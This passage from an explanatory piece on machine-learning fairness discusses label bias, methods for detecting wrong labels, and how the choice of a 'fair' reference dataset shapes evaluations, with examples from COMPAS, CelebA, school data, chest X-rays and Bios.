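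In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues fixed label bias at 20% and made positive examples from the protected group increasingly rare in training. Ordinary training became unfair to that group. Reweighting and a fairness penalty calculated on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Their own method adds a penalty calculated on unlabelled data,

(average predicted chance in one group − average predicted chance in the other)²

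and stayed close to equal selection rates throughout. It can do so because the unlabelled data do not share the training set's selection bias. The NeurIPS review of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called this assumption a critical limitation and noted that it is not obvious how to gather such data.

*ABCFair* (2024) found the same reversal without simulating the bias, using a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. Fairness and accuracy traded off on the biased labels but rose together on the unbiased ones. Methods that looked better on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

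All these results depend on the reference labels being fair. Wick and colleagues also scored their classifiers on COMPAS without equalising the groups. In that test, enforcing equal selection rates lowered the F-score when the simulated label bias was small, and raised it only once the bias was large enough.

### Checking for wrong labels

The labels of a group's strongest examples can help distinguish skewed sampling from biased labels. After the records are lost, nearly all women with excellent CVs are still labelled "qualified", but after the random relabelling only a third are. Favier and colleagues use this idea to build formal tests of whether label bias could have produced a dataset. The tests need very informative features, and they would miss a raised pass mark because it doesn't change the strongest candidates' labels.

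*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes a measure called separation difference, which needs no outside data. Computing it involves training a classifier on the recorded labels and checking how often it ranks a positive example above a negative one, both within each group and across groups. A large difference in favour of the advantaged group suggests label bias. But the other group's examples could also be harder to classify, so a large difference justifies inspecting the labels but doesn't prove they are wrong.

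Relabelling is more direct, and the gain can be large. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), training on cleaned CelebA labels for "mouth slightly open" raised the F-score by 10.18% compared with the original labels. The errors in the original labels were correlated with three other attributes, including smiling and blurriness. A model that accounted for this correlation recovered part of the gain without the cleaned labels. For a correlation sweep, it makes sense to relabel a random sample from every cell of the test set first, because every trained model is evaluated on that set.

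### Who decides what the fair version is

Whether a dataset is a distorted picture of a fair world depends on which world counts as fair, and data alone often can't settle that. Favier and colleagues give a toy dataset in which 45 of 63 men and 10 of 37 women have a positive label. The men's labels follow their degrees so closely that random errors cannot have affected them, so the men's true rate must be 45/63, or 71%. By the same reasoning, the women's true rate is at most 15/37, or 41%. Label bias therefore cannot have produced this dataset from a world in which men and women have equal rates. However, among people with the same degree, the women's positive rate is two thirds of the men's. Label bias could have produced that difference from a world in which only the degree matters.

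Legast and colleagues chose data with nearly equal pass rates and assumed that every student was labeled correctly. Girls passed slightly more often in the school data, and the researchers made StudentBalanced by removing 117 girls who had passed. If the girls really did better, this removal skewed an accurate sample. The comparison still measures how well each method recovers the chosen reference, but it doesn't test whether that reference is accurate.

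The same question arises in medicine. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays, using data in which the fluid was strongly correlated with pacemakers. Their "unbiased" test set has equal numbers of every combination of diagnosis, pacemaker status and sex. This is useful for testing whether a model uses the pacemaker as a shortcut, but the set may not resemble any hospital's patients. Heart failure can cause such fluid, and many people with pacemakers have heart disease, so the fluid and pacemakers may well occur together in practice.

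With COMPAS, people disagree about the facts as well as the goal. In the data, 61% of Caucasian defendants and 48% of African-American defendants have no recorded reoffence. Wick and colleagues point out that the labels cover only two years and that using them assumes no crime goes uncaught, while heavier policing of some neighbourhoods would add recorded offences there. If the whole difference came from policing, equal rates would be the better reference. If some of it were real, a test set with equal rates would not match any actual population, and a classifier tuned to it would make more errors on the people it was used for.

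Even when a difference between groups is real, it may not be the right target for a classifier. The large majority of nurses in Bios are women, which may reflect the profession accurately, but a recruitment service might still not want a classifier to use gender as evidence of who is a nurse. A study that uses the same number of examples for every combination of occupation and gender for this reason is making a decision about how the service should treat people, and should say so.
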